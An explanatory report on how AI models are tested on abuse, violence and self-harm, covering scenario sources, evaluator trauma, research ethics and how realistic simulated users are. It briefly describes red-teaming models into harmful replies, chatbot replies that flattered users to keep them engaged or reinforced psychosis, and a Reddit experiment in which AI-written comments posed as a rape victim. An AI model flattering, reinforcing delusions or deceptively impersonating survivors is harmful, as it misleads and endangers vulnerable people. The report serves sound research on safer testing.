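# Survivors' accounts and evaluator welfare in the testing of AI models on abuse, violence and self-harm

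## What is sensitive model testing, and who is exposed to risk by it?

Sensitive model testing means checking how an AI model behaves when the subject is abuse, violence, exploitation, self-harm or something similar. A tester sends the model a message, someone scores the reply, and the tester keeps the result so that the developer can fix weaknesses or compare versions of the model. AI companies do this both before and after they release a model. Universities, charities and government institutes also test these models from outside the companies.

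The tests exist because people bring these subjects to chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put that at 1.2 million people a week, which assumes 800 million weekly users, a number that OpenAI's page does not give. The percentage is also uncertain, because small errors in detection matter a great deal when an event is this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless user in a thousand would by itself produce a rate of 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and calls the figure its current best estimate.

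It is harder to establish how many survivors of abuse turn to chatbots. The figure in circulation, "at least one in four", comes from *Intentional By Design* (Holden, 2026), an article for Our Wave, a US nonprofit that runs an online community for survivors and is designing its own chatbot benchmark. Holden attributes the figure to a nationwide survey of 645 people, 259 of them survivors of sexual assault, but does not name the survey. It is very probably the one reported in *Bridging the Gaps* (2026), a needs assessment from the US National Sexual Violence Resource Center (NSVRC), because the counts match and Laura Sinko, who ran that assessment with a colleague at Temple University, is also Our Wave's director of research.

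The "one in four" figure comes from people close to the data, but it can't be traced further because *Bridging the Gaps* contains no figure on chatbots. Holden's wording also leaves it unclear whether the figure refers to the 259 survivors (about 65 people) or to all 645 respondents (about 161), many of whom were supporters of a survivor or members of the general public. NSVRC recruited through online research platforms and social media, and warns that the survey was too small for a comprehensive overview.

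The same survey does suggest why a free chatbot that is available at any hour and can be used without giving a name might appeal to survivors. Survivors named stigma or shame (52%), fear of disclosure (51%) and cost (46%) as major barriers to getting help, and respondents wanted digital services to be anonymous and open at all hours.

Children also use chatbots in this way. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,003 US children aged 9 to 17 from opt-in panels in late 2025 for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Of the 27% who reported an online sexual interaction, 15% had confided in a chatbot or asked it for guidance afterwards, according to the accompanying release, *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026). That is roughly forty children, too few for a precise rate but enough to show that it happens. Some victim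 services provide chatbots themselves. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline, for example, offers an AI chat named Ruth to people who cannot reach a live advocate.

### One test item from start to finish

In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that her former partner seems to know where she is. He has turned up at her gym twice, and last night he texted her the name of the café she was sitting in. She asks how he is doing it and what she should do. This situation is ordinary in this field. NYU Tandon's *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors* gives an ex tracking someone's location as an example of technology-facilitated abuse, along with spyware on a phone and an abuser who controls the victim's accounts.

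Suppose the scenario writer found the message in a survivor's forum post, changed a swimming pool to a gym and removed the names, but kept the text about the café because it makes the scenario believable. The survivor is now at risk without knowing it, because her former partner remembers sending that text and can recognise her from it. The post may also mention people who had no part in writing it, such as a child, a friend who let slip her new address, and the former partner himself, whom it accuses of something no court has examined. The scenario writer faces a different risk from reading dozens of such posts to find a suitable one, and some scenario writers are survivors themselves.

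The item then goes to a red-teamer. The term comes from US military exercises in which some of a force's own members played the enemy. Red stood for the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. For generative AI, red-teaming increasingly means provoking a model into replies it should not give, according to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024). With this item, the red-teamer can stay in the woman's voice and let the danger build over many messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests of that kind: simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm and harm to others in which the risk becomes clear only over time. The red-teamer can also write as the former partner, who has a plausible excuse and wants help finding her. Doing that well means thinking hard about how a stalker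 would ask. If the red-teamer gets the model to comply, they end up reading instructions for hurting someone.

Red-teamers vary widely. In an essay that presents no new data, Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research list salaried employees, outside experts, contract workers and volunteers. Employees have secure jobs but may not be free to refuse the task. Early in its model development, Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make its chatbot "behave badly" and then judge its replies. At the hacking conference DEFCON in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models in an event that the organisers opened to novices, including children.

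Suppose the model tells the woman that her phone is the likely cause and that she should delete any tracking app at once and confront him. The reply is fluent and friendly, but it could get her hurt, since deleting the app may alert the man who installed it and also destroys evidence. In the test, the bad advice harms nobody, because no frightened woman is waiting for it. But if the model runs on another company's servers, that company may now hold a copy of the forum poster's words.

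Before anyone can score the reply, someone must decide what a good one looks like. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing ideal and undesired behaviour, and has outside clinicians review its definitions. Its pre-release tests use conversations that its staff chose because they were likely to produce a bad answer. For the invented item, a reply might earn one point for asking whether the woman is safe right now, another for warning that removing a tracker can alert whoever placed it, and another for pointing her to a human advocate. A mistake in the criteria endangers people who never appear in the test. If the criteria omitted the warning about removal and rewarded quick practical advice, the reply above could pass, and the developer might release a model that gives it to survivors.

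With these criteria, the reply scores zero out of three. The rater enters the score with a short comment, then opens the next item. One such exchange is unlikely to trouble most people, but the hundredth might, or one that resembles the rater's own life. Psychiatrists and psychologists working with OpenAI reviewed more than 1,800 model responses involving serious mental health situations. The company also measured how often they agreed, which requires at least two people to read the same reply. An AI judge can take over much of the scoring, and OpenAI runs automated evaluations on sets of more than 1,000 hard conversations. People still have to write the criteria and check the judge's scores against their own.

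Each test leaves a record of the message, the reply, the score, the rater's comment, the model's version and usually a code for the rater. Testers keep the record so they can use the item again on the next model. Every copy renews the risk to the survivor and to the other people in her post. The record also creates a similar risk for the rater. If a rater who is also a survivor explains in the comment box why the advice would have been disastrous for her, the company's files then contain her own account as well.

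### What the work can do to a person

In everyday use, *trauma* means both a terrible event and its lasting effects. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5 (2013), defines a traumatic event more narrowly, as actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Years of humiliation, or of a partner's control over money, can do lasting damage but fall outside this definition.

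*Post-traumatic stress disorder* (PTSD) can follow such an event. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) summarises its four groups of symptoms: intrusive thoughts; avoidance of reminders of the event; negative emotions such as fear, blame, guilt and shame; and hyper-arousal, which includes irritability, watchfulness and trouble sleeping. For a diagnosis, the symptoms must last more than a month and cause real distress or difficulty in daily life.

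The DSM-5 definition of post-traumatic stress disorder does not require a person to have been present at a traumatic event. It also covers repeated or extreme exposure to the distressing details of such events, and gives as examples first responders who collect human remains and police officers who repeatedly hear details of child abuse. It excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures unless the exposure is related to the person's work. A rater whose job is to read accounts of rape on a screen all day can therefore meet this part of the definition, although a diagnosis also requires symptoms. How far the definition applies to AI testing is uncertain, because a volunteer at a hacking conference may not count as being at work, and because the definition presupposes a traumatic event, whereas a model can generate a detailed description of an assault that never took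 place.

*Secondary traumatic stress* refers to PTSD-like symptoms caused by other people's trauma. The concern was originally for therapists and social workers. Gonzalez and Matias write that DSM-5 added secondary trauma as an extension of PTSD. This is slightly imprecise, because the manual has the clause on work exposure but no separate diagnosis by that name. A related term, *vicarious trauma*, refers to a slower change in how people see themselves and the world, as they become less trusting, more fearful and more cynical.

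*Burnout* is emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a shrinking sense of accomplishment caused by chronic stress at work. It can occur without exposure to traumatic material, so an evaluator with an impossible quota of harmless items could burn out. The World Health Organization classes it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition.

*Moral injury* is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. Clinicians developed the idea largely through work with military veterans, and DSM-5 does not list it as a disorder. It centres on a person's judgement of what they did or allowed, rather than on the fear that is often prominent in PTSD. The red-teamer who wrote as the stalker is the person most obviously at risk. A rater might also develop moral injury after reporting the same dangerous reply for weeks and watching the company release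 the model anyway.

One person can have several of these conditions at once. Gonzalez and Matias distinguish clinical measures, which inform the diagnosis of an individual, from research measures, which describe a workforce or an occupation. The Maslach Burnout Inventory, the most familiar burnout questionnaire, is a research measure. A high average score in a survey of evaluators is a reason for concern about their work, but it does not show how many of them have a disorder.

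### What testers owe them, and who checks

Medicine and psychology had to work out long ago what researchers owe to the people they put at risk. The usual starting point is the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, after the scandal of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis for decades. The commission set out three principles:

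- **Respect for persons.** Researchers should treat people as capable of deciding for themselves, and should give extra protection to those whose capacity to decide is limited. In practice this means informed consent.
- **Beneficence.** Researchers should do no harm, and should make the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as they can. In practice they weigh risks against benefits before they begin.
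- **Justice.** The burdens of research should not fall on one group while another collects the benefits. In practice this governs whom researchers choose to study.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, applied these principles to research on computers and networks and added a fourth, *respect for law and public interest*, which asks researchers to obey the law, be open about their methods and answer for the results. Its more useful step for model testing was to ask researchers to identify everyone the work might affect, because a computer scientist can harm people without ever meeting them or thinking of them as subjects. For the invented test item, those people include the forum poster, her child, her friend and her former partner, along with the scenario writer, the red-teamer and the rater. The principle of justice matters most for the rater,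 because companies often send review work to low-paid contractors in countries where, as Gonzalez and Matias point out, mental health care is scarce.

Neither report binds a company. Universities enforce the principles through an ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board. This committee examines a study's plan before the study starts and can approve it, demand changes or refuse. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) shows the usual procedure for a study with a mild question. The researchers asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever sought advice from a chatbot when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 19.2%, after weighting, said yes. A board approved the study, adults in the household gave written consent for those under 18, and the minors then agreed for themselves.

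A company can have its raters read a thousand simulated suicidal conversations without an ethics review. The main US regulation, the Common Rule, covers research on human subjects that federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply the same review to their other studies, and journals usually ask for proof of it. The rule normally doesn't cover a company that tests its own product with its own money, though other laws may require a review, as US drug and medical device law does for clinical trials. Some companies run ethics reviews voluntarily. The rules differ in other countries.

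The explanation is partly money and partly how the Common Rule defines its terms. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a company can fairly say that it only wants to know whether its next model is fit to release. The rule also defines a human subject as a living person about whom the investigator obtains information, either by dealing with that person or through identifiable private information. In a model test, the investigator is studying the model. Posts on an open forum may not count as private, and posts without names may not count as identifiable. The raters are staff, and they become subjects only if someone sets out to study them. A review board could therefore correctly tell a university team running the invented test that, under the rule, the project involves no human subjects.

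## Where do test scenarios about abuse and self-harm come from?

The scenario writer in the invented example copied a survivor's message from a public forum. Test builders can also take survivors' words from published interviews or from helpline and clinic records, or ask survivors to provide accounts for the test. Others use invented scenarios. Survivors or practitioners can write these, a researcher can merge details from several accounts into a composite, or a language model can generate the whole conversation.

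| Route | Realism | Coverage | Consent | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | High: a survivor's own words, written to strangers | Only people who post, and only what they will say in public | Testers rarely ask | The poster and anyone the post describes; staff who read posts to choose them |
| Quotations in published research | High, though people talk differently to an interviewer | Whatever earlier researchers asked about | Given for the earlier study | The interviewee, usually behind a pseudonym |
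| Service and helpline records | High, though a trained listener shapes the conversation | People who reached the service | Given for help or care, if at all | Callers and clients; staff who read the records |
| Accounts given for the test | High | Whoever volunteers, though testers can recruit to fill gaps | Can be specific to the test | The survivor who tells the story; staff who hear it |
| Scenarios by survivors or practitioners | Probably fair to high | What the writers know | Writers agree to the work | The writers |
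| Composites | Fair: details may not fit together | Same as the accounts behind them | Testers rarely ask the people behind the details | Anyone whose borrowed detail is distinctive |
| AI-written scenarios | Mixed | Wide on paper, uniform in practice | Not needed, unless real transcripts shape the model | Mainly the people who check the output |

Researchers have measured realism mainly in AI-written scenarios. The rest of that column is a judgement from how people produced the material.

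### A test made from forum posts and old interviews

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) documents its sources in unusual detail. It covers such abuse by partners and former partners, as in the invented example. The team, from New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found no existing collection of survivors' questions, so it made its own.

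The researchers first derived 431 questions from earlier studies and graded each by how much of a survivor's voice it kept. Some repeated word for word what survivors had asked in interviews, such as whether an app still has access to your data after you uninstall it. Others were survivors' statements to which the team added a phrase like "What should I do". One report of an abuser who hijacked an account to impersonate the survivor became two questions, about how to detect this and how to respond. For the lowest grade, which contained no survivor's words, the team took a label from another paper, such as "Spyware installed", and wrote a question that a survivor might plausibly ask.

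Only 139 of the 431 questions were partly or wholly in a survivor's voice. Some of the abuse descriptions the team used came from studies of forums where perpetrators talk to each other, so a question drawn from the literature can differ greatly from anything a survivor said.

To add more questions from real people, Prakash and colleagues used the literature questions as search terms on Reddit and Quora. Software compared the meaning of each result with the original question, and they kept the two closest matches from each site. This added 340 questions from Reddit and 412 from Quora. The method was a sensible way to find relevant posts, but it could do little to widen the range of abuse covered, because a form of abuse that no earlier researcher had described would never have become a search term. They acknowledge that their set may miss such forms.

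The team then kept only questions that involved an intimate partner, involved abuse through technology and asked for technical help, which cut the pool from 1,183 to 385. From these they sampled 193, taking one to four for each combination of abuse and method in the pool and preferring those in a user's own words. The final set includes 120 questions from the two forums. The team flagged 54 questions in the set as potentially adversarial because the person asking seemed to want to spy on a partner.

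The researchers asked the questions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two assistants designed for people facing partner violence, Aimee and Ruth, the latter recommended by the US hotline. Two researchers scored 268 replies to the non-adversarial questions, checking them against about three trusted sources per question. They judged 86% of the replies imperfect in accuracy, completeness or safety. The paper's introduction gives 81%, apparently for accuracy and completeness alone. GPT-4o had the lowest share of unsafe replies, at 54%, and Aimee the highest, at 74%.

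The two most frequent safety failures were the ones in the invented reply about the tracking app. The raters noted 88 times that a model failed to warn against tipping off the abuser before collecting evidence, and 80 times that it failed to warn that changes could make the abuse escalate. Aimee and Ruth also answered about two-thirds of the adversarial questions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results are not scores for today's chatbots, but anyone can put the same questions to a newer model.

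### What survivors could judge, and what the team did not ask them

Prakash and colleagues left one criterion to survivors, whether a person could actually follow the advice. They argued that experts without survivors' experience cannot judge this. They screened 1,133 people on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, by asking about bad experiences involving technology. They identified 141 as survivors, and 114 completed the main survey with usable answers. Each rated five replies for $3.50.

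On average, participants felt most confident about following Aimee's advice, although the experts had marked Aimee's replies unsafe more often than any other model's. Participants also rated flawless replies no higher than flawed ones, though with only 22 flawless replies, the comparison may have missed a difference. They did notice things that matter in an abusive home. In their comments, they raised the fear of making the abuser angrier 72 times and complained about an overwhelming amount of advice 71 times.

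A survivor knows whether her husband would notice a new phone plan, but she may not know that a VPN, which hides an internet address, won't stop spyware already on her phone. A test team needs both survivors and technical experts, because either group alone would miss dangerous replies.

The team said it did not ask survivors to write the questions because using their actual situations, or having them discuss those situations at length with a model, might retraumatise them. The authors state that none of them has experienced partner violence, though two have training in advocacy and work directly with survivors. They also acknowledge that no group of survivors or practitioners checked the scoring criteria.

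Their reason is less persuasive because the same team recruited survivors for the survey. A university ethics board approved that survey, and the researchers avoided triggering language and read every model reply before showing it to anyone. The screening questionnaire asked people to describe what had happened to them. Rating advice on a stranger's problem is probably easier than writing about one's own, but the team had a workable way to approach survivors, pay them and let them decline.

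The people who wrote the 120 forum questions had no such choice. The team released the questions openly, along with the replies and ratings, and reprinted one Reddit post in the paper. A search engine can often find a quoted post, and posting in public is not obviously consent to this use. The ethics statement applies the principles of the Menlo Report and names the research team and the survey participants as the primary stakeholders. It describes the posters only as people with whom the study "indirectly engages". The team considers public posts unlikely to contain private information, which is hard to accept when people describe in them how a partner watches them.

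Using public posts shifted the risk from survivors who could have refused it to others who didn't know about it. The added danger to any one poster is probably small, since the post was already online and searchable. But someone who deletes a post cannot delete the copy in the dataset, and an abuser may be looking for such posts.

Some of the burden also fell on the researchers who read the material. They met regularly to discuss its emotional effect, and the team encouraged its members to take breaks and limit long exposure. The paper does not measure whether this helped.

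### Helpline and service records

A helpline transcript contains a whole conversation, whereas a forum post is usually a single message. The transcript includes the hesitations and half-answers that make a crisis hard to recognise, and researchers sometimes know what happened to the caller afterwards. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) lists one benchmark that uses crisis hotline transcripts, PsyCrisisBench.

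Records of crisis calls can be used for purposes other than helping the caller. *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (2024) used calls to Chinese psychological support hotlines to predict suicidal acts. That is different from testing a chatbot's replies, but a test builder would want the same kind of material. The paper prints model-written summaries of individual calls, including callers' states of mind and plans. People who call a hotline in a crisis are poorly placed to consider how the recording might later be used.

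Police and health records also leave out some kinds of abuse. Hawra Rabaan, a design researcher who has interviewed Muslim women about domestic violence, explains in Data & Society's *How AI Systems Can Misread Domestic Violence* that these services record what they can act on. Their records miss families stopping a woman from studying or working, the use of religion to control her, and pressure from relatives. A clinic form with one box for marital status cannot show that a woman has divorced in a US court while her community still considers her married, a situation an abuser can exploit. Many of the women Rabaan interviewed did not at first call their experiences violence, so they had no reason to report them.

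Rabaan writes about AI systems that assess domestic violence, but a test set built from the same records would have the same gaps. A chatbot could score well on it and still fail to help a woman whose brother-in-law controls her phone.

### Scenarios by practitioners, community members and survivors

Clinicians can write crisis scenarios without copying a real person's crisis. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. The study comes from Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers. The writing guidelines called for imperfect grammar, unstable emotions and everyday wording. The conversations cover 23 situations, including planning, the time after an attempt, psychosis and eating disorders.

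Because the writers made the conversations up, Scale AI could publish half of them without publishing a patient's words. It keeps the other half private to detect models that have trained on the public half. The results, from October 2026, show that invented material can reveal real weaknesses. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the clinicians' weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. In 35.3% of the conversations where models met every criterion for recognising the crisis, they still left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified.

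The messages are still a clinician's impression of how distressed people type. Clinicians mostly meet people who have sought care, and a counsellor trying to sound realistic may draw on a particular client without meaning to. In conversations with several turns, the user's later messages stay the same whatever the model replies. Reviewers removed scripts that stopped making sense, but a fixed script cannot show how a user would react to a given reply, for example by taking offence and leaving.

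Writing these scenarios also exposes the writer to distressing material. A supplement to DistressBench contains 20 red-team conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which someone had to keep playing a person in crisis. Eighteen of the conversations contained at least one violation, such as flattery that kept the user engaged or replies that reinforced psychosis.

The Mozilla Foundation describes a more collective method, which it calls federated, after federated learning, in which many devices help train a model while each keeps its own data. The partner was Kwanele South Africa, which builds a chatbot named Zuzi to give survivors of gender-based violence legal information and social support. It held two online workshops of two hours each.

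In the first workshop, small groups worked through five scenarios about a fictional person called K who wanted to know her rights and find help. Participants imagined what K would ask and which answer would help most. Then something unexpected happened in each story, and they discussed what could go wrong. In the second workshop, community members made up their own characters, tried the scenarios on Zuzi and compared what they saw.

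Fiction lets people use what they know without saying which parts happened to them. The groups also found problems that a foreign benchmark writer could easily miss. For example, Zuzi would have to cope with slang and misspellings in languages other than English, and a dropped connection could force a survivor to tell her story again from the beginning. The foundation's description omits how many people took part and how many of them were survivors, and it includes no comparison with another method. It is therefore evidence of little beyond the workshops being feasible and producing useful ideas.

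Our Wave, the survivors' nonprofit, wants survivors to review the chatbots' replies directly. Holden described its planned benchmark in June 2026, when the design was still in its early stages. It would test how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok respond to immediate danger, whether they show the same care to survivors from different backgrounds, and what they do when a person has not yet named an experience as abuse. That last part would address the gap Rabaan found in official records. Holden does not specify who would write the questions. The organisation hopes to publish a report, an academic paper and open data with privacy protections.

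Holden also gives a reason for wanting people to do the reviewing. Sachiko Kita, of Japan's Institute of Trauma Recovery, built an AI tool to classify how far survivors had recovered and tried it on interviews with 17 Japanese survivors. Its classifications agreed poorly with those of trained interviewers. The tool tended to class survivors as hopeful if they described overwhelming pain but ended on one hopeful sentence. Seventeen interviews and one custom tool cannot show how well AI judges work in general, but they are a reason to watch for this kind of error.

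Tests written by people with experience of suicidality are harder to find. These people mostly comment on tests that others have written. Spring Health, a mental health company, wrote a first version of VERA-MH, its test of chatbots and suicide risk, and then invited comments for 60 days. People with lived experience were among those it consulted. Participants at a March 2026 workshop agreed strongly that future work should centre affected users, such as at-risk adolescents, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026).

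### Composites and AI-written users

A composite scenario combines details from several posts, but it hides the posters only if each detail is ordinary. In the stalking example, the writer could take the gym from one post, a shared phone plan from another and the text naming the café from a third. That text is unusual enough that it could identify the person who posted it. Details from different lives may also contradict each other. If he tracks her through the phone plan, removing an app won't help, and a rater will give meaningless scores if the criteria were written for a different situation from the one in the message.

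Starting from material that describes no individual is safer. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, took behaviours from published questionnaires about violence and wrote fictional prompts around them. The University of Barcelona's bioethics commission confirmed that the study needed no formal review. This method avoids the issue of consent, and the prompts cover the subject as well as the questionnaires do. But a questionnaire item only describes a behaviour, so the researcher still has to guess how someone who lives with it would bring it up.

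Language models can generate many guesses about what users might say. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) used one model to play a person with a profile from a health survey and another to play the chatbot. The researchers told the first model to keep personal details private unless the conversation gave it a reason to share them. The conversations averaged about 12 user messages.

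*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, using 100 personas, of whom 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The team randomly assigned other traits, including age, money worries, isolation and willingness to talk. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 suggested details and phrases, which clinicians checked. A model then plays each persona in a live conversation with the chatbot, so the simulated user can react to the chatbot instead of following a script.

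Belli and colleagues considered asking people to play the users but rejected the idea because it raises ethical questions, costs too much and cannot keep up with the number of new models. Testing one company's model with VERA-MH cost them about $220 in computing. The method also has the advantage that no survivor has to supply a story and nobody has to spend the day pretending to be suicidal.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

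The evidence on realism is discouraging, though none of it directly compares simulated and real users in crisis talking to the same chatbot.

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared people talking about depression with AI-simulated patients, using seven models and two simulation methods. The people wrote an average of 18 words per message, while the simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319, depending on the set-up. The simulated patients also got better too fast. At any point in the first 16 messages, more than 40% of the people were still stuck in their problem, whereas the simulated patients began to move on around the third message and sounded increasingly positive from about the fourth. The simulated patients resembled one another more than the people did, and larger models were not reliably more realistic.

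Twenty mental health professionals largely agreed with the study's ranking of the simulators and described the less realistic conversations as too polished and articulate. The study's relevance here is limited because its simulators were made to train counsellors, and its "human" conversations came from actors and crowdworkers, as privacy rules prevented the use of real therapy sessions. Still, these limits don't easily explain the large difference in length.

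A simulated patient who calms down by the fourth message makes the test easy. The chatbot gets credit for an improvement that would have happened whatever it said, and the test doesn't show how it treats someone who is still desperate an hour later. The simulated patients have much the same bias as Kita's classifier, which labeled struggling people as hopeful.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version of VERA-MH, with ten personas and 90 conversations. Clinicians employed by Spring Health found the simulated users "mostly realistic" as people with mental health problems but only "somewhat realistic" in how they communicated. Several said the users repeated themselves. The clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of suicide risk 71.6% of the time. When they didn't, the clinicians nearly always saw less risk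 than the designers intended.

The more serious problem was how openly the personas disclosed suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' rating of disclosure matched what the designers intended only 36.5% of the time, although most mismatches were by one step on a three-step scale. People often hint at suicide without stating it, and hints are the hardest form of disclosure for chatbots to detect. If a persona that is meant to hint speaks plainly instead, a pass doesn't show that the chatbot can detect hints.

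Belli and colleagues point out that even a good rating from clinicians would leave doubt. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually more direct with a chatbot. There is no agreed standard of comparison. Outside mental health, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared people and simulated users in nearly identical conversations and found significant differences along with some consistency. Such an experiment would be much harder to run ethically with people in danger.

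Modelling simulated users on real people can make them more lifelike, but it brings back the use of real people's words, which inventing users was supposed to avoid. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) bases its simulator on transcripts of real counselling and checks its quality by comparing its messages with what the real client said next, in content and style. The closer the simulator comes to the client's own words, the better it scores. Even if the output is called synthetic, the transcript may come from someone who never imagined it would be used this way.

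People who invent scenarios also can't include what they don't know. Models tend to fill gaps with stereotypes, so Belli and colleagues removed race from their personas and withheld the names from the model. This avoids caricature, but a test without race cannot show whether a chatbot responds less carefully to a Black user's hints. VERA-MH is in English, and its personas reflect mainly US lives. A clinician could add a legally divorced woman whose community still considers her married, but only if the clinician had heard of such a case.

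### Invented survivors among real people

An invented account is harmless to readers as long as they all know it is invented. In 2025, a University of Zurich team studying whether AI could change people's opinions showed invented accounts to people who didn't know they were invented. For months, the researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. According to the forum's moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the Reddit accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, among others. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports more than 1,700 comments and describes one persona as a male rape victim who played down the trauma of his assault.

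The researchers read each comment to check that it was not harmful, and told the moderators about the study only after collecting the data. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that the researchers' instructions to the model said the forum's users had given informed consent, although they had not. The team argued that the study would have been impossible with disclosure and was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

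According to Swissinfo, a university ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies, and it was the only one that used AI bots. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks, including trauma, "minimal". It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit considered legal action.

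This experiment tested persuasion, not how a model treats survivors, but its comments were the kind of material that test builders now produce by the thousand. No one knows how much the comments hurt survivors who read them. A reader who had been raped could have taken the false victim's view of the assault he claimed as another survivor's honest judgement, or confided in him. Forum members who learn of the deception also have a new reason to doubt real survivors who post.

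The moderators did not object to all research on their forum. They contrasted the Zurich experiment with OpenAI's research, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts to test how persuasive its models were. Nobody in OpenAI's tests argued with an invented rape victim, though the tests did use members' posts as material.

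## Does it harm survivors to be asked about what happened?

Prakash and colleagues decided against asking survivors to write test questions because they feared making them relive the original trauma. Ethics boards often raise the same worry about trauma research, and psychologists have tested it in dozens of studies. Most adults who agree to answer questions about abuse or violence report mild distress, think the effort worthwhile and don't regret it. There is less evidence about people who have severe symptoms or still live with an abuser. The studies also cover only part of what a survivor might do in a model test.

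### What happens when researchers ask

Researchers usually measure these reactions with a few questions at the end of a session. Participants rate how far they agree that they gained something from the study, that it upset them more than they expected, and that they would still have taken part if they had known what it would be like. Disagreement with the last statement counts as regret. The Reactions to Research Participation Questionnaire, a widely used longer version, has 23 items and adds ratings of drawbacks, such as overly personal questions, and of trust in the researchers.

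Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues (2015), in *Does it hurt to ask?*, combined results from 70 samples totalling 73,959 adults. Taking part caused some immediate distress, but it was not extreme. People with a trauma history or PTSD were more distressed than others, particularly in studies that used interviews, but they still generally found the experience positive and did not regret it. Men and women reacted alike. In the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Study: For most, taking part in trauma research not harmful* (2015), Jaffe described the typical reaction as low to moderate stress with moderate to high benefit. DiLillo qualified this by noting that participants in well-run research are somewhere safe and can stop whenever they like.

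The pooled samples include people with no trauma history, so studies of survivors alone are a useful check. *Participation in Trauma Research* (Griffin, Resick and colleagues, 2003) examined how 260 survivors of domestic violence, 108 of rape and 62 of physical assault reacted to several kinds of assessment. The vast majority tolerated the assessment very well, and participants generally found it interesting and valuable rather than distressing.

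Experiments that ask some people about trauma and others about something neutral can separate the effect of the questions from the mood people arrived in, which a rating at the end of a survey cannot do. *On the Iatrogenic Effect of Sensitive-Topics Survey Research* (McMurtrie, 2023) reviewed 37 studies of paper and online surveys and found ten such experiments. Where the sensitive questions made people feel worse, the effects were small. One experiment screened US teenagers for suicide risk and found no extra distress at the time or two days later, even among those at high risk. In another, students spent two hours or more answering questions about trauma and sex, and rated ordinary stresses in their lives as worse than the study.

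At least half of the ten experiments found some such effect. A finding of no significant difference does not by itself prove the questions harmless, because a study with too few participants can miss a small effect. In *Does Answering Survey Questions About Mental Health Cause Distress?*, Paing, O’Keefe and colleagues decided in advance how large an effect would matter, then tested whether they could rule it out. They chose 0.2 standard deviations, a conventional threshold for a small effect. In the second of their two experiments, 441 people answered 40 questions about trauma symptoms, such as flashbacks, while 430 answered questions about their personality. Afterwards the first group rated their stress at 38.1 out of 100 and the second at 37.3, and the researchers could rule out an effect as large as 0.2 standard deviations.

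The groups differed a great deal when asked whether the research had made them think about things they didn't want to think about. The trauma group averaged 2.75 on a five-point scale and the others 1.94, a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. So a short questionnaire can bring back unwelcome thoughts without raising stress in the next few minutes. The experiment did not follow people into the evening, and its questions covered only symptoms, not the events behind them.

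### Interviews, symptoms and surprise

Talking about a trauma is much more distressing than filling in a questionnaire about it. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* describes an earlier study by Resick and colleagues, in which 100 women with PTSD after interpersonal violence had three days of assessment before psychotherapy. Of these women, 8% found the questionnaires distressing or very distressing, compared with 19% for the clinical interview and 53% for talking about the trauma itself. Even so, 95% were willing to do a similar assessment again. These women were seeking treatment, which gave them a reason to take part that a volunteer in a model test would lack.

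PTSD also affects how people react to questionnaires. In *Does trauma survey research cause more distress than other types of survey research?*, Ferrier-Auerbach, Erbes and Polusny (2009) randomly assigned patients in an outpatient PTSD programme to answer questions about trauma or about other matters. Those asked about trauma felt sadder and more tense afterwards, but they felt they had gained as much as the others and were as willing in hindsight to have taken part.

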